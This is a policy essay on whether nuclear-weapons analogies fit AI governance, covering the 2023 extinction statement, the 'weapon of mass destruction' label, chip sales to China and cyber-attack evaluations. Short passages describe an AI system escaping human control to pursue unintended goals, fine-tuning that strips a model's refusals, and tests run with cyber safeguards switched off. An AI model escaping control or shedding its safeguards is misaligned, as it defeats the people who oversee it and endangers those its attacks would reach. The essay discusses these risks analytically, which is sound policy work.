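# Nuclear-weapons analogies in AI policy: when they clarify and when they mislead

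## The nuclear comparison and how to test it

Nuclear analogies in AI policy compare advanced artificial intelligence with some part of nuclear history to argue for or against a policy. Heads of AI companies, politicians, UN officials and academics all use them. The sentence "AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean many different things, because a speaker can compare any part of the AI industry with any part of nuclear history, including bombs, uranium, power reactors, a wartime crash programme, a long stand-off between superpowers, an inspectorate and treaties. Two people who accept the comparison can therefore want opposite policies. Someone thinking of bombs wants to keep AI technology at home, while someone thinking of reactors may want to sell as much of it abroad as possible.

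Seven versions come up often:

- AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war, so governments should give it the same priority, or even class it as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), the legal family that takes in nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons.
- Selling advanced AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to a rival, so the United States should not do it.
- AI chips are like enriched uranium, the scarce ingredient of a bomb, so whoever controls the chips controls who can build the most capable systems.
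- Exporting AI is like exporting reactors, where the seller sets the technical standards and keeps the customer for decades, so a country should sell early and widely.
- A finished AI model is like weapons technology, so a government may decide which foreigners can use it. This version bears on the June 2026 export order on the models of the AI company Anthropic.
- The competition to build advanced AI is like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, or like the mutual deterrence that followed, so states should plan for a sprint or a stand-off.
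- AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, or its own arms treaty.

### The nuclear side

Nuclear energy comes from fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits into two smaller ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The IAEA's *What is Nuclear Energy?* describes this as a chain reaction. The reaction runs steadily if each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. If each causes two, a single fission leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation and more than a million in the twentieth, all within a fraction of a second.

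Reactor operators hold that number at one, partly with rods that absorb spare neutrons. Bomb designers push it as high as they can, which requires nearly pure material, according to engineers Marder interviewed for *Nuclear Reactors and Nuclear Bombs* (2011). Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Raising that share, called enrichment, is slow and expensive because uranium-235 is almost identical to the far more common uranium-238. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent or more. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors and which chemists can separate from the spent fuel.

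In policy discussions, "fissile material" means the highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) and plutonium that can be used to make a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), which the American advocacy group updated in 2024, identifies the lack of such material as the main constraint on anyone trying to build a weapon. Non-proliferation, the policy of stopping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, therefore centers on monitoring the material and the plants that make it, since governments cannot remove the physics from textbooks.

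The legal core of that policy is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a bargain between two classes of state. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers five countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The remaining parties promise not to make or accept them, and to let the IAEA apply safeguards (accounting and inspections) to all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and a claim on the related equipment and knowledge, and all of them, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may leave on three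 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 but have been quarrelling over it for years. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, pointed out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each also stalled over a single regional issue. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still split over every part of the bargain, including disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Anyone who proposes the treaty as a model for AI is proposing this exchange, with its permanent inequality between the five nuclear-weapon states and the rest, and has to say what the rest would get.

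### The AI side

The AI systems in these arguments are mostly large models that produce text, computer code or images. A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model data, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training a leading model takes enormous quantities of data and many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power these chips supply.

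Training a model produces a file of weights. To run the model, an operator loads this file onto chips, which calculate a response to what the user types. Answering one user takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took, though a company with millions of users still needs a great deal of it. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough chips can run the resulting "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

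AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it. States built the first bombs in secret. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

### How an analogy supports a conclusion

Some analogies only illustrate a point, while others support an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard names for the parts of an analogical argument. The source is the familiar case, and the target is the new one. The mapping pairs items in the source with items in the target. The inference, which is the step people care about, is that the target probably has some further feature because the source has it.

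The psychologist Dedre Gentner compares a battery to a reservoir. Both store potential energy and release it to drive something else. A beginner who knows that a reservoir runs down as people draw on it can correctly infer that a battery will run down too. The inference holds even though reservoirs are vastly larger than batteries and full of water. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) explains that an analogy carries over relations between things and leaves behind most of their attributes. But if the beginner also infers that a few days of rain will recharge the battery, that inference fails, because it depends on a catchment open to the sky, which batteries do not have. Since the same mapping supports one inference and not the other, it makes little sense to ask whether a battery is "really" like a reservoir.

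Philosophers sort the features compared in an analogy using terms that date to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and that Mary Hesse adopted in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the set of features the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of source features not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target. An analogy might teach something new about these. Hesse wanted a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. She also held that an analogy breaks when the target is found to lack an essential property of the source. For instance, physicists had built the theory of heat conduction on a comparison with a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view they had to give up the comparison once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

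The trouble is that "essential" doesn't specify essential to what. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry objects that nobody can say which differences matter until they know what conclusion the analogy is supposed to support. It prefers a later account by the philosopher Paul Bartha, in which an advocate must first explain how the shared features are connected, within the source, to the feature to be inferred. Only then can a critic look for a critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that breaks that connection.

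### Four questions

Put into plain words and applied to nuclear comparisons, Bartha's account comes to four questions.

1. What does the speaker map to what?
2. What does the speaker infer about AI, or about what governments should do with it?
3. Which property of the nuclear case does that inference depend on?
4. Does AI have that property?

If AI lacks the property that the inference from nuclear weapons depends on, the inference fails, however many other resemblances there are. If nobody knows whether AI has the property, the inference is a guess worth investigating. If AI does have it, the inference gains some support, but an analogy only makes a conclusion plausible, and establishing that conclusion still requires evidence about AI itself. Differences that don't affect the inference are not objections to it.

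How much a similarity or difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters depends on the claim the analogy is used to support. Klyman and Piliero list ten of each and conclude that the differences matter more. They correctly list as a difference that AI can resemble human intelligence, but this has no bearing on whether a government can restrict the supply of chips. They also note that developers often release AI openly. This nearly rules out keeping a finished model out of foreign hands, but it hardly affects the claim that frightened rivals tend to cut corners.

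Question three can be the hard one, because people also get the nuclear half of the comparison wrong. Klyman and Piliero mainly argue that non-proliferation works far better for nuclear technology than it could for AI because a sharp line divides civil from military nuclear programmes. AI has no such line, they say, since the model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This is the right kind of objection because it names a property that the inference needs. But the nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest. They treat the reprocessing of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, whereas some power reactors burn fuel made with separated plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists also warns that commercial plants that enrich uranium for reactors can be reconfigured to enrich it for bombs. A fair part of the line between peaceful and military use comes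 from governments' treaty promises and inspections rather than from the technology itself.

This does not make the comparison sound, because an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and there is no agreed equivalent for an AI model. But it does mean that a critic has to show that governments could not draw a workable line for AI, not merely that they had no ready-made one.

### What scholars use the comparison for

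Most people who draw on nuclear history in academic work know about these differences. The fullest survey of that work is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened them by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up their reference lists. The survey covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or dealt with extending existing law to AI weapons.

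The papers fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war, for hints about how societies respond to a technology that does not fully exist yet. A second group covers international security, including races, deterrence, and denying rivals key inputs. A third looks for models for international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA. The newest group deals with domestic safety rules and draws on nuclear power plants rather than weapons. Some of these papers propose, for example, that developers should have to demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as modern nuclear safety regulation requires of plant operators. Others look at how nuclear liability law channels claims to the operator and requires insurance, or at how the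 industry reports accidents and near misses. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic, which is not surprising, since a regulator can require a company to prove its product safe whether or not the product resembles a nuclear weapon.

The 43 works repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to see or count than physical nuclear material. It also develops faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Compliance with an AI agreement would be much harder to check. No AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has occurred, so governments do not agree on the danger as they did after 1945. Outside critics usually add that AI is a general-purpose technology, used for many tasks across the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow function.

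Hatz's main finding is that these differences weaken the comparison less than critics suppose, because scholars often use it for purposes that do not require the two cases to be closely alike. One purpose is to borrow precise concepts, developed over decades of thinking about deterrence and arms control, to describe a rivalry that works differently. Hatz cites a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, who combined the security dilemma of an arms race, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, with features of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Whether that result is right depends on the model's assumptions about AI, not on the Cold War origins of its concepts.

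The comparison also serves as a warning. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warn that rivals cannot be expected to find an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The third use is to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. Serious officials in the 1940s considered handing the most powerful technology on earth to an international authority, so a similar idea for AI is harder to dismiss as naive.

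Hatz grants that these uses need some minimal common ground. The warnings probably need more than that. "Rivals will not see a plan that freezes the leader's advantage as fair" is an ordinary inference from the 1940s to AI, and it depends on both cases involving deep distrust between a leading power and its challenger. The Baruch lesson therefore has to be tested like any other analogy, though it passes because that distrust is very likely present in the AI case. Widening the range of proposals is different because it requires only the claim that an idea deserves a hearing.

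Hatz's selection criteria also matter, because they would have excluded most essays that simply argue the comparison is a bad one. Such essays would usually lack a nuclear case or a recommendation. The 43 works are by people who had already decided that nuclear history was worth their time, so it is not surprising that they found uses for it. Hatz did not set out to measure whether those uses led to better policy.

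The larger gap is between scholars and everyone else. In public argument, people mostly use the comparison as a template or as an alarm. António Guterres, as UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and oversees nuclear plants. Elon Musk called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero collect all three examples. A template requires the closest similarity, because an institution copied from one field will work in another only if the properties it relied on are also present there. Hatz makes the same point about transferring policies directly, so the scholarly defence of the analogy does not justify copying an agency. An alarm requires only that AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war, and it doesn't depend on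 how uranium behaves, how inspectors work or who owns the laboratories.

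## The extinction statement and the label "weapon of mass destruction"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a list of signatories. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The statement is among the best-known nuclear comparisons in AI policy, and one of the most modest, because it compares only the scale of the possible harm.

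More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Some signatories knew nuclear policy well, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

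The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and to show them how many others shared those worries. A short sentence suited this purpose because it left out most of what the signatories might have disagreed about. It doesn't give a probability or date for extinction, describe how AI would cause it, or recommend any particular law.

The extinction statement also does not claim that AI works like a bomb. Viruses and warheads have almost nothing in common except the number of people they could kill, so a list that includes both can only be a ranking of priorities. That ranking depends only on whether AI could cause deaths on that scale, with a probability high enough to worry about.

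The press release went a little further than the statement. Its headline compared the size of the two risks, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who thought extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war could still sign the statement, because extinction would be worse, but would find the headline harder to accept. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also called for the same level of effort on AI risks that governments had put into reducing nuclear risks.

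### Two definitions

Calling AI a weapon of mass destruction implies that AI is a weapon, which the signatories of the 2023 statement did not claim. The label can be checked against at least two quite different definitions.

In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to separate them from ordinary arms. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. A new technology of any kind can therefore qualify if it is a weapon and is destructive enough.

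American criminal law defines the term to include much smaller weapons. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death if anyone dies. The definition covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals, any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. It also covers any "destructive device", which includes bombs and grenades in the text reproduced by the legal website Justia, so a single hand grenade can qualify. But the definition has no clause for future weapons of comparable effect, so a new kind of weapon that killed a million people might not be covered.

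### Three things that people call AI weapons

The answer for AI depends on what does the damage and who, if anyone, is directing it.

A model that an attacker directs to break into computer networks and disable them is being used as a weapon, so it plausibly meets half of the UN test. It does not yet meet the other half. To kill on the scale of an atomic bomb, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water and hospital care over a large area for a long time, and none has done so. The model is therefore not a weapon of mass destruction under the UN wording, though it could later become one. It is not one under the American statute either, because software is not on the statute's list. An attack meant to release poisonous chemicals from a factory would be harder to classify.

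A biological weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction under both definitions, whether or not AI helped someone build it, but a model that helped is more like an expert adviser or a piece of laboratory equipment. Few people would call a uranium centrifuge a weapon of mass destruction, yet governments restrict centrifuges tightly under non-proliferation rules, which cover assistance as well as weapons. The label is therefore wrong for such a model, though restricting the model may still be right. If the model instead helps to build a cyber weapon, even the weapon itself falls outside the American list, and it meets the UN test only if its effects are catastrophic.

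Neither definition fits a system that escapes human control, though such a system might do the most harm. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future "powerful AI" that has no body but could act on the internet, order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. If such a system pursued something its developers never intended, nobody would be using it as a weapon, even if it used weapons itself. The American offence requires "a person" who uses, threatens or plans to use the weapon. Treaty promises and threats of retaliation likewise depend on people and governments being able to decide not to attack.

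In the press release for the 2023 statement, Hendrycks listed malicious use among the immediate risks and spoke separately of future AIs that could threaten human existence. The label "weapon of mass destruction" fits the threat from future AIs worst, and that is the threat the word "extinction" brings to mind.

### The case against the label

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn rejected the label in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers in June 2025. "It's not a weapon at all", they wrote of AI. One of their three reasons, that AI has no scarce ingredient equivalent to enriched uranium, is more relevant to supply controls than to the scale of harm. The other two concern the label itself.

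Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI is more general-purpose than nuclear fission. The most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They expect the most common uses of AI to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as tools that support decisions. They accept that a model might make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, but they say that having more people with physics doctorates does too, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons.

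This is a good argument against applying the label to AI as a whole, but a weaker one against treating particular models or abilities as dangerous. A regulator can control one pathogen without controlling all of biology, and the June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted named models. The comparison with doctorates also leaves out how easily software can be copied. A physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help a terrorist, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, often with the refusals removed.

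Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI's value to a state is continuous: a country with a slightly worse model is slightly worse off. They compare AI in this respect to aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, whose value depends on how good they are. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much acquiring a first weapon matters.

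The contrast is real but somewhat overstated on the nuclear side. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, which makes little sense if only the first one matters. More importantly, the argument is about strategic value to states, while the extinction statement is about harm. A technology can gradually become more valuable to its owners and still, at some point, become capable of causing a catastrophe.

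The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the label in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), in the context of a dispute over who should control AI. The US Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had pointed out that people like Amodei compare AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company.

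Patel rejects the comparison because a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of uses. Applied to the industrial revolution, Thompson's logic would have let the government requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who objected. Industry did produce terrible weapons, including chemical and eventually nuclear ones, but free societies restricted those weapons without taking over industry. For AI, Patel likewise wants bans on specific destructive uses that would also be unacceptable if a human did the work, such as launching cyberattacks, along with laws against government abuse. Patel worries that a government could stretch broad terms like "catastrophic risk" to cover a model that criticises its policies. The 1948 clause on future weapons is similarly open-ended.

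The industrial comparison gives a good reason not to let the label settle who owns AI companies, but it also supports going further than a ban on destructive uses. Patel lists nuclear weapons among the things industrialisation made possible, and governments did more than ban their use. They restricted who could possess them and monitored the material needed to make them, because punishing someone after a nuclear attack would come too late. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that gave its users comparable power.

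In *Today's AI Threat*, an early 2024 essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, causing harvests to fail even in countries that were not bombed. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI as a similar disruption that spreads through connected systems with uncertain effects. They say it has already begun, through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media that make people unsure what is real. They also warn that equating AI with the immediate effects of nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

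Their comparison draws attention to slow damage that people would miss if they looked only for a single AI "explosion". It is compatible with the 2023 ranking, because harm that builds up gradually can still deserve priority. A nuclear winter, for example, could kill more people than the blasts. But the comparison with famine can't establish whether disinformation could do harm on that scale.

### Can harm jump?

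The main reply to the argument from continuous value is that harm may rise abruptly even when ability rises smoothly. If an attack requires 20 steps in a row to succeed, with no retries, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 90 percent reliability per step, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 82 percent. Real attackers can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a steady gain in reliability can turn a rare success into a routine one. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold, which it reaches when each fission causes an average of one more.

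Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this pattern. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack without human help. In the first half of 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model had access to them from the start.

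The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

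One would expect a threshold to produce a jump from no successes to unbroken success, but this jump is in a test score. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results indicate what someone could do with stolen weights or after defeating the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can do. The test also doesn't measure how many people would be hurt by an attack on a real network, since the network was simulated.

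Another reply concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, for which both sets of critics make an exception. The essay in AI Frontiers accepts that a breakthrough could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make having the technology all-or-nothing after all, but it calls the concept of superintelligence ambiguous and unproven. Dwarkesh Patel agrees that if a single organisation gained an insurmountable lead, no private company should hold such power, but he expects many competitors instead.

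The disagreement is partly about how long a lead would last. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up, but not if rivals keep matching each new model within a year or so. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, so even an all-or-nothing advantage can be temporary. How long a lead would last matters less for harm than for power, since many organisations owning extremely dangerous models could be worse than a single owner.

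### Evidence of harm by late 2026

The best measurements concern computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

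A month later these partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) were as serious as the model had estimated.

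Repairs went much more slowly. The software's maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs, but also that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

These numbers show an ability that could do great damage, but they count flaws, not victims. The weapon label fits poorly here because finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it. The same model therefore helps both attackers and defenders, whereas setting off a bomb in a city does nothing to protect it. Which side benefits more from the model depends heavily on how fast people install repairs.

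Attackers have begun to use AI as well, mostly for familiar work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their goals. Early in November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

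Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The two reports are compatible if criminals are using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses faster. But the agency's tone has since sharpened. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). So far the attacks look like ordinary cybercrime getting worse, but the tests suggest that more serious attacks are becoming possible.

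Biological weapons matter more for the label, since a single successful attack could kill on the scale that the 1948 definition was meant to cover. The evidence is also harder to interpret. Researchers can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another only the internet, then compare their performance on relevant tasks. A better score shows that the model helps with those tasks, but not whether anyone could complete the rest of the work, which includes practical skills that are hard to learn from text. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help. A month later Horowitz and Kahn still thought it uncertain whether such risks were real or hypothetical. These positions are compatible, since Anthropic was taking a precaution and had not established that the risk was real. Both also predate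 large improvements in AI models.

### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the global consensus behind nuclear controls to the weapon's specific and destructive use.

People have to judge the danger of AI from tests, forecasts and arguments, and they can draw different conclusions from the same test result. One reader of the Zero Energy results may conclude that the model could attack a power company, while another may object that the test was a simulation with the safeguards off. The 2023 signatures were partly an attempt to show that many experts were worried before any disaster had happened. Expert opinion is some evidence of danger, but it is far easier to dismiss than the destruction of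 a city. Hendrycks compared the task to the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built the bomb.

Years of widespread AI use without a mass-casualty cyberattack would be some evidence that such attacks are difficult or that few people want to carry them out, but much weaker evidence about the risks from systems more capable than any yet built. No one would survive extinction to learn from it, so people who wait for a demonstration of that risk will not get one in time to act.

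A smaller disaster might produce agreement, though perhaps only about what caused it. After a cyberattack that killed thousands, governments would accept that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous, but they would learn little about whether a future system could escape control. Governments can also agree on a danger without agreeing on a remedy. The Baruch Plan failed within a couple of years of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968.

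## Selling AI chips to China compared with selling nuclear weapons

If advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, selling a rival the hardware to build it looks reckless. Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew that conclusion in January 2026 in response to a US government decision.

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and the US government would collect a 25 percent fee on the sales, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that only "approved customers" could buy the chip and that Trump said President Xi Jinping had responded favourably.

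For years both American parties had agreed on keeping the best chips from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the change by arguing that Chinese AI systems running on American chips would leave the United States with some leverage, while a ban would push China to develop its own chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, but now they would judge each application case by case. The rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half of that chip's US sales. Exporters also had to certify that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the military out.

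At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called selling advanced AI chips to China "crazy" and said "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published within a week, he added that the seller was also bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings, mocking people who count it as an American win if China's AI runs on American hardware.

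Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered twice that spring. He called the comparison "lunacy" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April and "stupid" when speaking to students at Stanford in May. Both companies have money at stake, but their interests are not entirely separate, since Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted.

### Amodei's argument without the bomb

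Put together, Amodei's public statements that January amount to roughly this argument:

1. Within a few years, AI could be better than people at almost everything, so that a large data centre would hold what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses".
2. A government that controlled such a system could use it to repress its own people and perhaps to defeat other countries in war.
3. The Chinese government might well use it in those ways.
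4. China would take much longer to build such a system without American chips, because the United States is years ahead in making them.
5. The delay is worth more than the money and influence that the sales would bring.
6. Therefore the United States should not sell advanced AI chips to China.

The boldest of these claims is the forecast of a "country of geniuses", which Amodei expects within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though he concedes that progress might not continue at its past rate. His claim about delay is more modest than the nuclear comparison makes it sound. He told Axios that cutting off the chips "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", as quoted by Finviz. This is an argument for slowing China down for some years, and it doesn't assume that China can be kept from powerful AI permanently.

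None of the six steps mentions nuclear weapons. The comparison mostly supports step 5. Nobody asks what price would justify selling a warhead to North Korea, so a listener who accepts the comparison stops asking what price would justify selling chips. But that is reasonable only if selling chips has almost no benefits to weigh against the harm, and Huang's whole argument is that the benefits are large.

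The choice of North Korea makes the comparison more forceful without adding evidence. North Korea is a poor and isolated dictatorship, and most governments would refuse to sell it any weapon. China, by contrast, is a huge trading partner and has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Americans worry about selling it chips because it has the engineers, electricity and money to make very good use of them.

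A nuclear warhead is a finished weapon, ready to use when it arrives. Chips need a data centre, power, training data and skilled researchers, who must spend months training a model, and then somebody must choose to do harm with it. A single warhead can also destroy a city, whereas a single H200 has no military importance. Any danger from chips comes from having tens of thousands of them together.

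The North Korea comparison does show that the many AI chips China already has, which Huang stressed repeatedly, do not by themselves make further sales harmless. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to sell it more.

### Patel's retreat and Huang's reply

The longest public argument about the comparison is the exchange between Huang and Patel in April 2026. At the start of *Jensen Huang*, Patel said that he was playing devil's advocate and did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea.

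Patel began with the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just found. He asked whether it would threaten American security if China had enough chips to train a model like that and run millions of copies. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of hardware that China already had in abundance. He thought AI was supposed to find bugs, and that the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

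Patel replied that it mattered who reached this level first and with how much compute. Because an American company had reached it first, that company could give other American companies time to repair their software before releasing the model. The number of chips also limits how many copies of the model can run, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States should always be first and have more compute, but he said Patel's argument worked only if China had none.

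Then Patel quoted the Boeing line, and Huang called it lunacy. Patel tried enriched uranium instead, which Huang called a "lousy" analogy. Patel then asked how compute could not be a weapon if it could run a model that broke into all American software. Huang returned to dialogue with China, America's lead, and the downsides of giving up the Chinese market, without saying whether compute was a weapon.

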